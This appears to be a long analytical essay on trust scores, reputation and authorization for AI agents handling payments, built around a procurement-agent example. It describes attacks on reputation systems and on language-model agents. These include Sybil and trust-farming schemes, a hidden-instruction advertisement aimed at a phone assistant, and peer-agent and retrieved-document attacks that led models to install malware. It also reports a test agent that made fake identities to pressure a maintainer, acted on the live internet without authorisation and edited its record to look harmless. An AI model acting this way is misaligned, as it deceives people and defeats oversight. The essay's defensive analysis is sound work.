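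It is less clear how an agent's failure should affect another agent that vouched for it. If the voucher loses nothing, it can endorse anyone without risk, so endorsements are worth little. If it takes the full penalty, careful agents will stop vouching for newcomers, and an enemy could win an agent's endorsement and then fail on purpose. A partial penalty is the obvious compromise. With ω = 3, half the penalty would lower a voucher's long clean record from 1.00 to 0.93, while a failure of its own would lower it to 0.86.

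### Four schemes for agents

ERC-8004 is a proposal for keeping agents' records on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. According to *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores*, a Digital Bytes newsletter article, the developers proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025, with a launch on the main network set for 29 January 2026. It has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a token, the Reputation Registry stores feedback about agents, and the Validation Registry handles independent checks of what they did. Kroehl reports a scanner that lists 44,355 agents on ERC-8004. The ledger makes posted feedback hard to alter, but it doesn't show that the feedback was true or that each good review came from a different customer.

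The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) takes credit ratings as its model. AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents, gives each agent a trust tier and a trust score. The tier reflects how strongly a registration authority verified the agent's identity, and the score, from 0 to 1, summarises its behaviour. A fully verified agent may score 0.30 because it behaves badly, while an agent that hasn't proven the organisation it claims to belong to may score 0.85. Hood insists that receivers keep the tier and score separate. But the suggested components of the score include "provenance", which covers the method of verification, so a receiver that weighs both tier and score could count the same verification twice.

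Under this draft, new agents should start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60, but each issuer otherwise chooses its own formula, as credit bureaus do. Before using a score, the receiver has to check the issuer's signature, confirm that it recognises the issuer and check that the score is recent enough. The suggested maximum age is 24 hours for reading data and 30 seconds for a purchase. Age is measured from when the issuer computes the score, so a score computed ten seconds ago counts as recent even if all the evidence behind it is two years old. Hood also advises issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshed exactly every five minutes, each score would be too old for a purchase 90% of the time.

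*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) calculates an agent's score by averaging five equally weighted marks out of 100: whether someone has verified the agent's code, its success rate, the consistency of its behaviour, its time in service and its freedom from anomalies. Each successful payment adds half a point, up to 30 points, and various offences subtract points. The score determines how much the agent may spend. At 80 points or above, the limit is 50,000 dollars per payment, which is just enough for request (b).

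An average of this kind lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. An agent with no verified code still scores 100 if it has full marks elsewhere and the maximum bonus. Hood warns issuers against linear averages for this reason, and recommends that a low mark for provenance or attestation dominate the total. Nipu and colleagues also combine scores in a way that gives more weight to the weakest.

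Sharif's draft is the one with an explicit rule for idle agents. The penalty is 10 points after 30 days, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90. The draft says the last penalty effectively drops an agent to the lowest level, where it can spend nothing, but this is true only for agents with fewer than 50 points. An agent with 90 points falls to 60 and may still make payments of 1,000 dollars. The penalty also disappears when the agent becomes active again. Someone who takes over a dormant account might therefore restore its full score with one tiny payment, unless the waiting periods for promotion also apply to returning agents, which the draft does not specify. Sharif's August 2026 revision keeps the same rule.

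The two drafts disagree about how much issuers should disclose. Hood wants issuers to publish their methods and break each score into its parts, so that receivers can audit it. Sharif would show the parts only to the agent's owner, since an attacker who knows the weakest part can focus on it. Both concerns are reasonable, but a receiver that sees only the total score cannot tell whether it comes from good conduct or from age.

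Kroehl proposes a different kind of check in *Trust Without Trusting*. His company, MolTrust, runs a registry that computes trust scores from interaction records signed by both parties. The paper's title calls the protocol "recomputable", but outsiders are meant to recompute a test of whether a group of companies followed its own published admission rules, not the trust score. Anyone can download the data and rerun the test, which has five conditions, including a 31-day waiting period, at least 101 qualified participants in the full version, and at least four independent clusters among them.

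Recomputing catches a registry that applies its rules dishonestly to the published data, but it does not catch false data. Each participant's trust score is one of the inputs, so if the registry published a wrong score, everyone who recomputed would get the same wrong answer. Kroehl acknowledges that the registry holds only dozens of agents so far and that nobody has tested its defences against attackers on a large scale.

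Hood's and Sharif's documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. The task force has endorsed neither document, and the standard notice on each says others should cite it only as work in progress. In his diagram, Sharif also assigns the role of trust authority to AgentPass, which has the same name as the website he lists. This doesn't make the proposals bad, but a company that adopts one is relying on its author's judgement rather than an agreed standard.

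### Many names and new names

In a Sybil attack, one operator registers many agents that pose as separate parties and praise one another. John Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. The Beta formula doesn't protect against this. If fifty fake agents each report two good dealings with a fifty-first, its score rises to 0.99.

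Defences try to identify which agents have the same owner. Sharif gives the example of a developer with 100 low-level agents, each allowed to spend 50 dollars a day, which could together spend 5,000 dollars a day. The draft therefore caps total spending for each developer, and payments between a developer's own agents earn no points. This works as long as each developer has only one account, but if accounts are easy to open, a fraudster can open a hundred of them.

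Kroehl's registry checks for agents with suspiciously similar supporters by measuring how far their sets of endorsers overlap, and groups agents whose overlap is above 0.8. The usual measure divides the number of endorsers two agents share by the number of different endorsers they have between them. On that measure, two agents with nine endorsers in common and one each of their own score 9/11, or 0.82, and are grouped, while two with eight in common and two each of their own score 0.67 and are not. The registry also penalises agents with endorsements from fewer than three lines of business. This makes endorsements harder to fake but hurts honest specialists. An agent that only buys office supplies, for example, might need endorsements from agents in travel and music to avoid the penalty.

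An operator with a bad record can also abandon the name and register a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When names are free, anyone whose reputation falls below a newcomer's will soon start again as a newcomer. Under Hood's draft, for instance, an agent with a score of 0.20 could re-register and start at 0.40 or more. The receiver can remove this incentive by giving newcomers very low trust, but then honest newcomers have to build up trust from almost nothing, which is the social cost in the title.

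Friedman and Resnick considered two solutions, charging for names or issuing each person a single name that they cannot replace. Kroehl's registry does something like the second. It attaches violations to the operator, so registering a new agent does not clear them. A determined fraudster can still set up a new company, though this takes more time and money than creating a new key. The method also reduces privacy, since the registry has to know who operates every agent. One badly built agent may also damage the reputation of its operator's good ones.

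### Cheap ways to a good record

Some agents get a good record by taking only easy tasks. They may do so innocently, like a procurement agent that only has to order paper and pens.

The natural remedy is to keep a separate score for each kind of task. If 90 of the 98 requests were for small bills, 6 for large ones and 2 for payments to new accounts, the scores would be 0.99, 0.88 and 0.75. If the agent had never asked for a payment to a new account, its score for that task would be 0.50, the same as a stranger's. Separate scores reflect the payments agent's evidence much more fairly, but each score rests on less of it. The rarest tasks, which often matter most, may never have enough of a record for their scores to be useful.

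An agent can deliberately build a reputation through many small, honest deals before committing one large fraud. Sharif calls this trust farming and tries to slow it down by making agents wait at least 7, 14 and 30 days at successive levels, a minimum of 51 days before they can reach the top. The wait also delays honest agents, which lose business as a result.

Sharif accepts that a patient attacker could still reach the top level in a little over 60 days, but suggests that operating legitimately for that long might cost more than the fraud would bring in. That seems unlikely, because a successful payment adds half a point whatever its size, so 60 one-dollar payments earn the full 30-point bonus. The attacker also needs decent scores in the other areas and must appear legitimate for two months, but an agent at the top level can spend $200,000 a day.

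The draft treats any payment above five times the agent's average as an anomaly, so it would flag request (b) if the agent's earlier payments were small. The agent would lose 5 points, but the draft does not require the payment to be stopped. It treats the new recipient as information only. A company that adopted the scheme would be wise to hold such payments until someone had reviewed them.

Reputation deters fraud only when it is worth more than the fraud. If the procurement agent's reputation earns its operator 40 dollars a day, and a replacement would need 51 days to build the same reputation, losing it would cost the operator about 2,000 dollars. That loss outweighs the gain from a 500-dollar fraud but not from a 50,000-dollar one.

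### Reputations that change hands

People can buy a reputation instead of building one. Digital Bytes points out that an agent could build up a score on ERC-8004 and sell the identity to a criminal, who would then have access to any service that relies on the score. ERC-8004 identities are ERC-721 tokens, the kind used for many digital collectibles, so their owners can transfer them. The receiver of a request could reset the record whenever it sees a transfer, but a seller can avoid this by handing over the private key instead or by selling the whole company. A strict reset rule would also hurt honest buyers of a business, who would lose part of what they paid for.

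Theft is worse for the receiver because the thief has no reputation at stake, since the agent's owner bears the loss when the score collapses. Sharif estimates that a stolen top-level key could cause up to 200,000 dollars of damage before anyone is likely to notice, assuming that the thief imitates the agent's usual behaviour. The draft's main remedies are daily limits, a search for unusual payments and revocation within a second of the owner's request. The last two work only if a person or the system detects the theft.

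An enemy can also lower an agent's score by impersonating it. Under Sharif's rules, when someone claims to be an agent and fails the identity check, the real agent should lose 10 points and its anomaly count goes up. Six failed attempts could take its bonus from plus 30 to minus 30. This rule contradicts Sharif's claim elsewhere in the draft that outsiders cannot trigger anomalies without the agent's credentials. A failed check should count against an agent only if there is evidence that the agent was responsible.

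### Three cases from open-source software

The best-documented attacks on reputation so far come from open-source software, where volunteers called maintainers decide whether to accept code from strangers. Like the payments agent, they have to decide how much a requester's record should reduce their scrutiny.

XZ Utils is a data-compression package that most versions of the Linux operating system include. An account in the name of Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to share control, which he eventually did. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to a great many servers. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it that March after noticing unusually slow logins on his machine. It had not yet spread much beyond test versions of Linux. No formula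 for trust decay would have helped, because nobody had seen a failure that could lower the account's score.

The second case shows how much faster software can build a record. An agent called "Kai Gritun" joined the code-hosting site GitHub on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Maintainers accepted several of them, including some in important projects. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of its skill. One recipient was Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports Socket's warning that agents able to submit so many changes could help set up later attacks on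 important software.

Digital Bytes compares the two cases and overstates what the agent achieved, concluding that it compressed into days what had taken the XZ attacker much longer. The attacker, Jia Tan, had won the right to publish releases, while the agent, Kai Gritun, had some accepted changes and a sales pitch. Digital Bytes also attributes the XZ attack to a state without giving evidence, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it. Still, a count of accepted changes is plainly a weaker sign of commitment than it was when each one took a person an evening. Maintainers who want an equally strong sign would have to give more weight to things that still take time, effort or money, which would again burden honest newcomers.

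In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a test agent had tried to manufacture support for itself by creating fake online identities. The agent was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project, and the identities were meant to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer spotted that the code was malicious and rejected it. This was the most serious case in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

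eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* notes that the conditions were unusual, with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. The institute's technical paper, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, adds that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, earlier work on Sybil attacks and discarded names assumed a person who decides to cheat, whereas here an agent came up with both tactics during a task. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity.

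## The trustworthiness of the requester and the risk of the request

Suppose nobody has bought, stolen or padded the procurement agent's record, and its score of 0.99 correctly means that 99 in 100 of its requests are sound. The score is the same for the request to spend 50 dollars on supplies and the request to send 50,000 dollars to a supplier's new account. Any extra danger in the second request must come from the request itself or from whether the agent is authorized to make it.

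### Agent, request and entitlement

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, request risk is a property of the request, and entitlement is a relation between the two.

| | What it depends on | Request (a) | Request (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The requester's skill and honesty | 98 sound requests | The same 98 sound requests |
| Request risk | The cost of granting it wrongly | 50 dollars | 50,000 dollars, perhaps beyond recovery |
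| Entitlement | The company's rules for this agent and this action | May have small bills paid | May have the supplier's bills paid, but perhaps not to a new account |

The risk of a request depends on more than the amount of money involved. A payment the bank can reverse is less risky than one it can't, and a request for data is riskier the more data it covers. An agent that needs one customer's delivery address but asks for the whole customer file increases what could leak without making the request more useful.

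Entitlement can change while the agent and the action stay the same. For instance, the finance director may revoke a permission, and the agent's good behaviour does not restore it.

The distinction between trustworthiness and risk predates AI agents. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposed it for people who work together. In this model, a manager deciding whether to delegate a task judges the employee's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the manager) and integrity (keeping to principles that the manager accepts). She judges the risk by the situation's possible gains and losses, leaving aside her relationship with the employee. She delegates the task if her trust exceeds the risk.

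Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone. That willingness creates risk only when someone acts on it. The payments agent can therefore trust the procurement agent equally on both requests and still pay only one.

But their model has no common scale for trust and risk, so it is unclear what it means for one to exceed the other. It also doesn't represent entitlement separately. A manager may trust an employee completely and still have no right to let him sign the company's contracts.

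### Who may say what about whom

An agent can lack the entitlement to assert a fact, just as it can lack the entitlement to request an action. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) calls the entitlement to assert something "standing" and studies coding agents that must choose between two software packages in a public catalogue. The publisher of one package falsely states in its own description that the rival package is no longer being developed, which often leads the agent to choose the publisher's package. Searching for forged identities or hidden commands finds nothing, because the publisher posts the sentence lawfully under its own name and gives no instructions.

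It may be hard to find out whether anyone still maintains the rival package, but it takes one lookup to see that the publisher making the claim doesn't own it. Let s be the speaker, u the subject of the claim and k the kind of claim. The claim is admissible if

s = u, or s ∈ A(k),

where A(k) is the set of parties that the catalogue's operator has designated to make claims of that kind. So publishers may describe their own packages, and the operator may mark any package as obsolete, but a publisher may not declare a competitor's package dead. None of this requires anyone to know whether the claim is true.

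Louck and colleagues also told the model who was speaking by putting the publisher's name in front of every description, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases. With a valid signature, the attack succeeded in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

Deleting the inadmissible sentence worked much better. It stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded and left all 348 honest choices in the comparison unchanged. The first figure is less impressive because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. The rule's weak point is that a language model must first find the claims in ordinary prose. Two models that read the same 600 pairs of honest descriptions flagged eight between them but agreed on only two.

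That study didn't involve payment requests, but the rule fits request (b) well. The claim concerns the supplier's bank account, and the speaker is the procurement agent. Unless the company has designated that agent to report changes of account, the payments agent can disregard the claim without deciding whether the letter is genuine. If the procurement agent forwards a statement signed with the supplier's own registered key, the speaker is the supplier and the claim is admissible. An email with the supplier's name at the bottom doesn't qualify, because anyone could have written it.

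The rule has two limits that would matter to a payments agent. Parties can still lie about themselves, so a real supplier could claim to have delivered goods that never left its warehouse. The rule can also suppress true warnings. Louck and colleagues give the example of a developer who reports a security flaw in someone else's package, and they recommend designating recognised security teams for such claims. A payments agent can also act on the warning itself, because doing so usually does little harm. If the procurement agent reports that criminals have taken over a supplier's account, the payments agent can hold the next payment and ask, even though the procurement agent has no standing to make that claim. The payments agent should never make a payment on the basis of a claim made without standing.

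### How sure the payments agent needs to be

Suppose the company does let the procurement agent name new accounts, so it is entitled to make both requests. The payments agent still has to decide whether they are safe enough to grant.

Let p be the probability that a request is sound, B the benefit of granting it if it is sound, and L the loss from granting it if it isn't. The expected value of granting is

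pB − (1 − p)L,

and the value of refusing is 0. Granting is better when pB > (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, so the payments agent should grant the request only if

p > L/(L + B).

Suppose paying the small bill promptly is worth 5 dollars to the company, and a wrong payment would lose the whole 50. The threshold is 50/55, or 0.909, and the agent's 0.99 is well above it. If paying the large bill promptly is worth 100 dollars and a wrong payment would lose 50,000, the threshold rises to 50,000/50,100, or 0.998, and 0.99 isn't enough. A 1% chance of losing 50,000 dollars costs 500 dollars on average, five times what prompt payment is worth.

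This puts trust and risk on a common scale, which the model of Mayer and colleagues lacked. The possible gains and losses set the threshold, and the receiver estimates p from what it knows about the requester.

It also means that a company can make a request acceptable by reducing the loss instead of looking for a more trustworthy requester. If the company could recover 80% of the money from a wrong transfer on average, L would fall to 10,000 dollars and the threshold to 0.9901. The expected value of granting (b) would then rise from −401 dollars to about −1 dollar. Holding payments to new accounts for two days, so that the bank can still cancel them, might therefore help as much as several hundred more sound requests from the requester.

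L should include all the harm a mistake would cause. If losing $50,000 means the company can't pay Friday's wages, its loss is larger than $50,000 and the threshold is higher.

### What a check is worth

Besides paying or refusing, the payments agent can have someone phone the supplier on a number already on file. Suppose the call costs 5 dollars of staff time and always reveals whether the request is sound. The payments agent then pays only sound requests, so the expected value of checking is pB − 5.

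| Expected value at p = 0.99, in dollars | Request (a) | Request (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Grant without checking | 4.45 | −401 |
| Check, then grant if sound | −0.05 | 94 |

For the small payment, the call costs as much as the company could gain from paying on time, so it isn't worth making. The payments agent should refuse the large request without a call, but a call makes that request worth 94 dollars.

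Real checks are less reliable, since a supplier's clerk may confirm an account number without looking it up. If the call catches only 95% of the unsound requests, the ones it misses create an expected loss of 25 dollars on (b), and checking is still worth 69 dollars. Refusing becomes the better choice only if the call misses more than about 19% of the unsound requests.

In general, a reliable check costing c is better than granting the request outright if (1 − p)L > c, so the receiver can safely skip the check only when p is above 1 − c/L. For request (b), that threshold is 0.9999. An agent would need 9,999 sound requests and no failures for its Beta score to exceed that, so no realistic record can replace a 5-dollar phone call.

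A newcomer starts at 0.5 under the Beta formula. If it asks for the 50 dollars, granting the request has an expected value of −22.50 and checking it −2.50, so the payments agent should refuse. If it asks for the 50,000, checking has an expected value of 45, so someone should phone the supplier, as they should for the agent with 98 sound requests. The requester's record therefore changes the decision only on the small payment.

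People often say the opposite about trusted partners, that they have earned the right to make big requests. The result depends on the check costing little compared with the loss. If no good check exists, or it would take a week, the agent could rely on a strong record for a large request too. The starting value of 0.5 is also a convention. If nearly all newcomers are honest, the payments agent should start them higher, and might pay their small bills at once.

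### From small requests to large ones

So far p has been 0.99 for both requests, which assumes that an agent's record on small requests predicts its behavior on large ones. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the calculation.

If the record did carry over, the payments agent would only need a longer one. After r successes and no failures, the Beta score is 1 − 1/(r + 2). With 499 sound requests, the score is 500/501, which is exactly the threshold for (b), and one more would raise it above the threshold. In general, an agent with no failures needs about L/B successes, which is 500 here.

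A patient fraudster can do the same calculation. If he sends 500 honest requests for small bills, the payments agent will release the 50,000 dollars under its own rule, which works out to 100 dollars for each honest request.

Suppose that 1 in 100 requesting agents belongs to a patient fraudster, who is perfectly honest on small requests and cheats on the first large one. The rest are honest but make an occasional mistake, so that each of their requests has a 0.999 chance of being sound. A fraudster's agent is certain to reach 499 sound requests in a row. An honest one does so with probability 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.61. Among agents with a spotless record of that length, the share of fraudsters is therefore

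0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.61) ≈ 0.016.

The record has raised the chance of fraud from 1% to 1.6%, because the fraudster is more careful than honest agents. The Beta score is above the threshold of 0.998, but the chance that a large request from such an agent is sound is at most 0.984. These numbers are invented, but a record can only help tell agents apart if they behave differently while it is being built, and a patient fraudster takes care to behave like an honest agent during that time.

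In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the record is good evidence of ability, because an agent careless enough to get one request in twenty wrong would have almost no chance of producing 499 sound ones in a row. It is weak evidence of integrity, because an agent that could have stolen only 50 dollars had little temptation to resist.

Mayer and colleagues suggest that even judgements of ability may not generalise across dissimilar tasks, because they regard ability as specific to a domain. They give the example of an employee who is excellent at technical analysis but whom nobody would send to make first contact with an important customer. They write that the question "Do you trust them?" must therefore be followed by "trust them to do what?" This is a theoretical proposal, not an experimental finding, but it fits the case of the forged letter, since handling small bills gives the procurement agent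 no practice at spotting a forgery.

Another reason for doubt is that criminals who forge letters target large sums, so an honest agent will meet more deception in its large requests than in its small ones. Its success rate will then be lower on large requests, even if it is equally honest and able at every size.

Controls also make a record harder to interpret. Mayer and colleagues warn that under a strong control system, people may attribute good conduct to the controls rather than to trustworthiness. If the payments agent blocked every unlisted account while the procurement agent was building its record, the 98 sound requests are evidence of how the procurement agent behaves with that block in place. A company that removes the block because the record is good is relying on evidence from conditions that no longer apply.

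### The request as evidence

The content of a request can also change p. If the procurement agent is asking for a payment to a new account for the first time, that is a reason to doubt the request, however reliable the agent has been.

Bayes' rule shows by how much. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a request is sound. Suppose that 1 in 200 sound requests names a new account, while half of the unsound ones do, because a thief usually needs to send the money to a new account. A new account is then 100 times as common among unsound requests. The payments agent should therefore divide the odds by 100, which leaves 0.99 to 1, so the probability that (b) is sound falls from 0.99 to just under 0.50.

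Paying without a check now has an expected value of about −25,000 dollars. The phone call is still worthwhile, with an expected value of about 45 dollars. Even the score of an agent with 9,999 sound requests would fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 on such a request, which is too low to justify paying without the call.

The calculation treats the agent's record and the new account as independent evidence, so it may overstate how far to trust a reliable agent's request. When an agent rarely makes mistakes, an unsound request from it probably means that someone has stolen its key or deceived it. The record is weak evidence about either danger, and we would expect to see a new bank account in both cases.

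Some authorization systems already count signs of this kind. For example, the *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) adds 20 points to a risk score if a request comes from a network address outside the company and 15 if it arrives outside working hours. It also adds points for how sensitive the resource is, so the score mixes evidence about p with the size of L. Keeping the two separate is more useful, because a phone call can settle whether a midnight request is genuine but won't make the resource less sensitive.

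Requests that are harmless individually can also do harm together. A fraudster who can't get 50,000 dollars at once might send 1,000 requests for 50 dollars each. If the payments agent puts p = 0.99 and B = 5 into the rule every time, every request passes. Both numbers should fall as requests accumulate, but an agent that looks at each request alone will miss this. The company needs only so much paper, so the 200th order in a day has no benefit and is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

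Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, and each restart is harmless, but together the restarts keep it offline. Du and colleagues propose adding up risk over a whole task and comparing the total with a limit, an approach they trace to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and name limiting this kind of accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field.

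### The safety margin ratio

Shi and colleagues put the comparison of trust and risk into a formula for agents. They borrow the idea of a safety factor from engineering, where a bridge has to be able to carry more than its expected load. Their safety margin ratio is

SMR = T/R,

where T is the system's "trust capacity" and R is the "risk load" of the action. The agent may act by itself if the ratio reaches an upper threshold. Between the upper and a lower threshold a person has to confirm the action, and below the lower one the system blocks it.

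T is a product of scores between 0 and 1. Some cover the agent's beliefs, including how reliable its information source is and how confident the model is, and others cover its plan, including how trustworthy the tool is. The requester's reputation isn't among them, though a designer could easily add it. R is the largest of three scores, which cover how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how far the damage could spread. Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of R, so it measures only how bad the result could be.

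They consider a phone assistant that reads whatever is on the screen. Its user opens a web page with an advertisement that contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to transfer 100 to a certain account.

1. The assistant reads the text with a confidence of 0.9, but the text comes from an unverified web page, which has a source score of 0.1. Trust in the belief is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
2. A transfer has nothing to do with browsing the web, and the user hasn't confirmed it aloud, so trust in the plan is 0.3.
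3. The action moves money, so its risk is 1.0.
4. The ratio is 0.09 × 0.3/1.0 = 0.027, against a threshold of 1.5.

The system then warns the user and asks whether to proceed. Under the paper's own rules, it should have blocked the request without asking, because the ratio is so far below the threshold. The example is a thought experiment with scores chosen by Shi and colleagues, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

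The usual worry about such a ratio is that enough trust can offset any amount of risk. If an action's risk doubles, a requester with twice the trust gets the same answer as before. The worry is more pressing when a formula adds trust and subtracts risk. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an agent's readiness to hold authority as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, with every input between 0 and 1. Raising trust by 0.4 therefore offsets an increase in risk from zero to the maximum. The paper describes the weights as uncalibrated design values.

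The formula of Shi and colleagues gives some protection against this. T can't exceed 1, so when R = 1.0 the ratio is at most 1, and no action at the top of the risk scale can reach a threshold of 1.5. But the same limit applies to a transfer that the user requests in person. With that threshold, the agent can never take the riskiest actions alone, whatever the trust scores are.

Below the top of the scale, the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows how to set. Suppose a designer uses the procurement agent's 0.99 as T and requires a ratio of 1.2. If she rates the risk of request (b) at 0.80, the ratio is 1.24 and the payment goes through. If she rates it at 0.85, the ratio is 1.16 and it doesn't. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that 0.85 is right and 0.80 is wrong. Measuring more aspects of trust also lowers an agent's overall score, because the individual scores are multiplied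 together. Two scores of 0.9 give 0.81, while five give 0.59.

The best reply is to keep the ratio and change the scales. The rule p > L/(L + B) is equivalent to

[p/(1 − p)] / [L/B] > 1.

This is also trust divided by risk, but trust is now the odds that the request is sound, and risk is the loss compared with the benefit. Request (a) has a ratio of 99/10, or 9.9, and request (b) has a ratio of 99/500, or about 0.2. People can dispute each number and improve it with evidence, such as by counting how many requests turned out to be sound or asking the bank how often it recovers money. A company that doubts its estimates can require a ratio of 2 or 5 instead of 1.

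On these scales, high trust can still outweigh high risk. This is reasonable if p is accurate, just as it is reasonable to board an aircraft because crashes are rare. But p may come from a record that a fraudster has manufactured, and the calculation can't detect this from the record alone. A company can limit the damage by applying fixed rules before it calculates anything. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) does this by using risk estimates only to rank the actions that policy already permits, decide which need review and prioritise controls, so a bad estimate can't authorize a forbidden action. A payments agent built this way would refuse to change a supplier's bank details for any agent without permission, whatever its score, and would use the ratio only to decide which permitted payments need a phone call.

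## How language-model agents respond to a requester's identity

An agent built on a language model reads the request, the sender's name and any badge or score as a single text, and its response depends on tendencies it acquired in training. Unlike the payments agent described so far, it may not estimate how likely a request is to be sound and compare that estimate with a threshold. Researchers measure these tendencies by changing what a model reads about a source and recording whether it acts differently.

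Such experiments can fail to separate compliance from discrimination, the ability to tell sound requests from fraudulent ones. Suppose a payments agent pays 60% of sound requests and 20% of fraudulent ones. If a "verified" label raises those figures to 80% and 40%, the agent has become more compliant but no better at telling the requests apart. If the label makes it pay 80% of the sound requests and only 10% of the fraudulent ones, it discriminates better. An experiment that contains only fraudulent requests can't show whether discrimination has improved, because it doesn't measure how the label affects payment of sound requests.

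### Requests from a peer agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether language models with access to a computer's command line would install malware. The harmful instruction came directly from a user, from a document the model retrieved while answering an ordinary question, or from another agent that had read such a document.

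The table gives the percentage of models that carried out the instruction, in the original paper and in a later revision. The last column counts each variant of the attack separately, using the revision's detailed results.

| Where the instruction came from | First version, 17 models | Revision, 18 models | Revision, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | 41.2 | 94.4 | about 74 |
| A retrieved document | 52.9 | 83.3 | about 58 |
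| A peer agent | 82.4 | 100 | about 81 |

The revision tested six variants on every model and counted a model as vulnerable if any variant worked, which helps explain the much higher figures.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The first version of their paper supports this fairly well, since eight of the ten models that refused the user went on to obey the peer. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the user but refused the peer. The revision supports the conclusion much less, because only Llama 4 refused every direct variant and then obeyed a peer. That one model accounts for the whole gap between 94.4% and 100%. The revision also reversed the order of users and documents, which suggests that the wording of the attack matters at least as much as its source.

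Other things changed along with the sender. The direct and retrieved instructions came with urgent, manipulative wording, while the peer agent could pass on the bare command, which gave the receiving model fewer signs of manipulation. The receiving agent had also been told in its standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so a model that obeys may be doing the job its developer described.

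A further test in the same paper makes peer trust alone an even less likely explanation. The researchers gave three models a narrow tool, meant only for testing a network connection. The attack still worked on all three when it came from a user or a document, but on none when it came from a peer, because the receiving model used only the network address from the peer's message. With a more flexible tool, all three obeyed the peer again. If models simply trusted peers most, the peer's request shouldn't have been the one that failed.

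To isolate trust in peers, an experiment would have to change only the sender and keep the wording, instructions and tools the same. These models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### A safety credential on a wrong answer

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) comes much closer to changing only the label. It adapts Solomon Asch's 1951 conformity experiments, in which a person judged the length of lines after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. In the new version, a language model reads a multiple-choice question and scripted answers from seven other participants, who all choose the same wrong option.

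The researchers tested twelve open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions. They first asked each model every question alone and kept only those it got right. The conformity rate is then

number of times the model adopts the group's wrong answer / number of questions it had answered correctly alone.

The denominator leaves out a few unreadable replies. Since the model has already solved every question, a switch to the group's answer means it gave up a correct judgement.

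In some trials, the participants had group labels, such as "Group Blue" or "AI assistant", and the model was told its own group. In others, the label was a safety credential stating that an agent had passed a safety audit or had safety training. Nothing in the prompt let the model check the credential.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Conformity rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Seven participants without labels | 13.3 |
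| Seven from another group | 7.6 |
| Seven from the model's own group | 16.7 |
| Seven with a safety credential | 23.5 |
| Six with the credential, while one with it answers correctly | 20.6 |
| Six with the credential, while one without it answers correctly | 35.8 |

The credential raised conformity by about 10 points, to 23.5%, which is three times the effect of membership in the model's own group. But the 23.5% appears to come from models that held the credential themselves. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own standing, the rate was 19.6%, a rise of about 6 points. Some of the 10-point rise therefore probably comes from the model belonging to the same group as the others.

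The last row is the strange one. In Asch's experiments a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but here an ally without the credential raised it from 23.5% to 35.8%. A low opinion of the ally can't justify this. Suppose a question has k options, the ally is right with probability q, and it chooses evenly among the wrong options when it is mistaken. Its vote for the correct answer should multiply the odds of that answer, compared with the group's answer, by

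q(k − 1)/(1 − q).

This is more than 1 whenever q is more than 1/k. With four options, the vote of anyone who is right more than a quarter of the time should make the model less willing to follow the group, which also has one fewer member.

Contrast is a more plausible explanation. When all seven participants have the same credential, the model can't use it to choose between them. When one participant lacks it, the credential looks relevant to the dispute. Soffer and colleagues found a similar effect with meaningless colours. Conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own colour group rose from 16.4% to 22.5% when a correct ally had the other colour.

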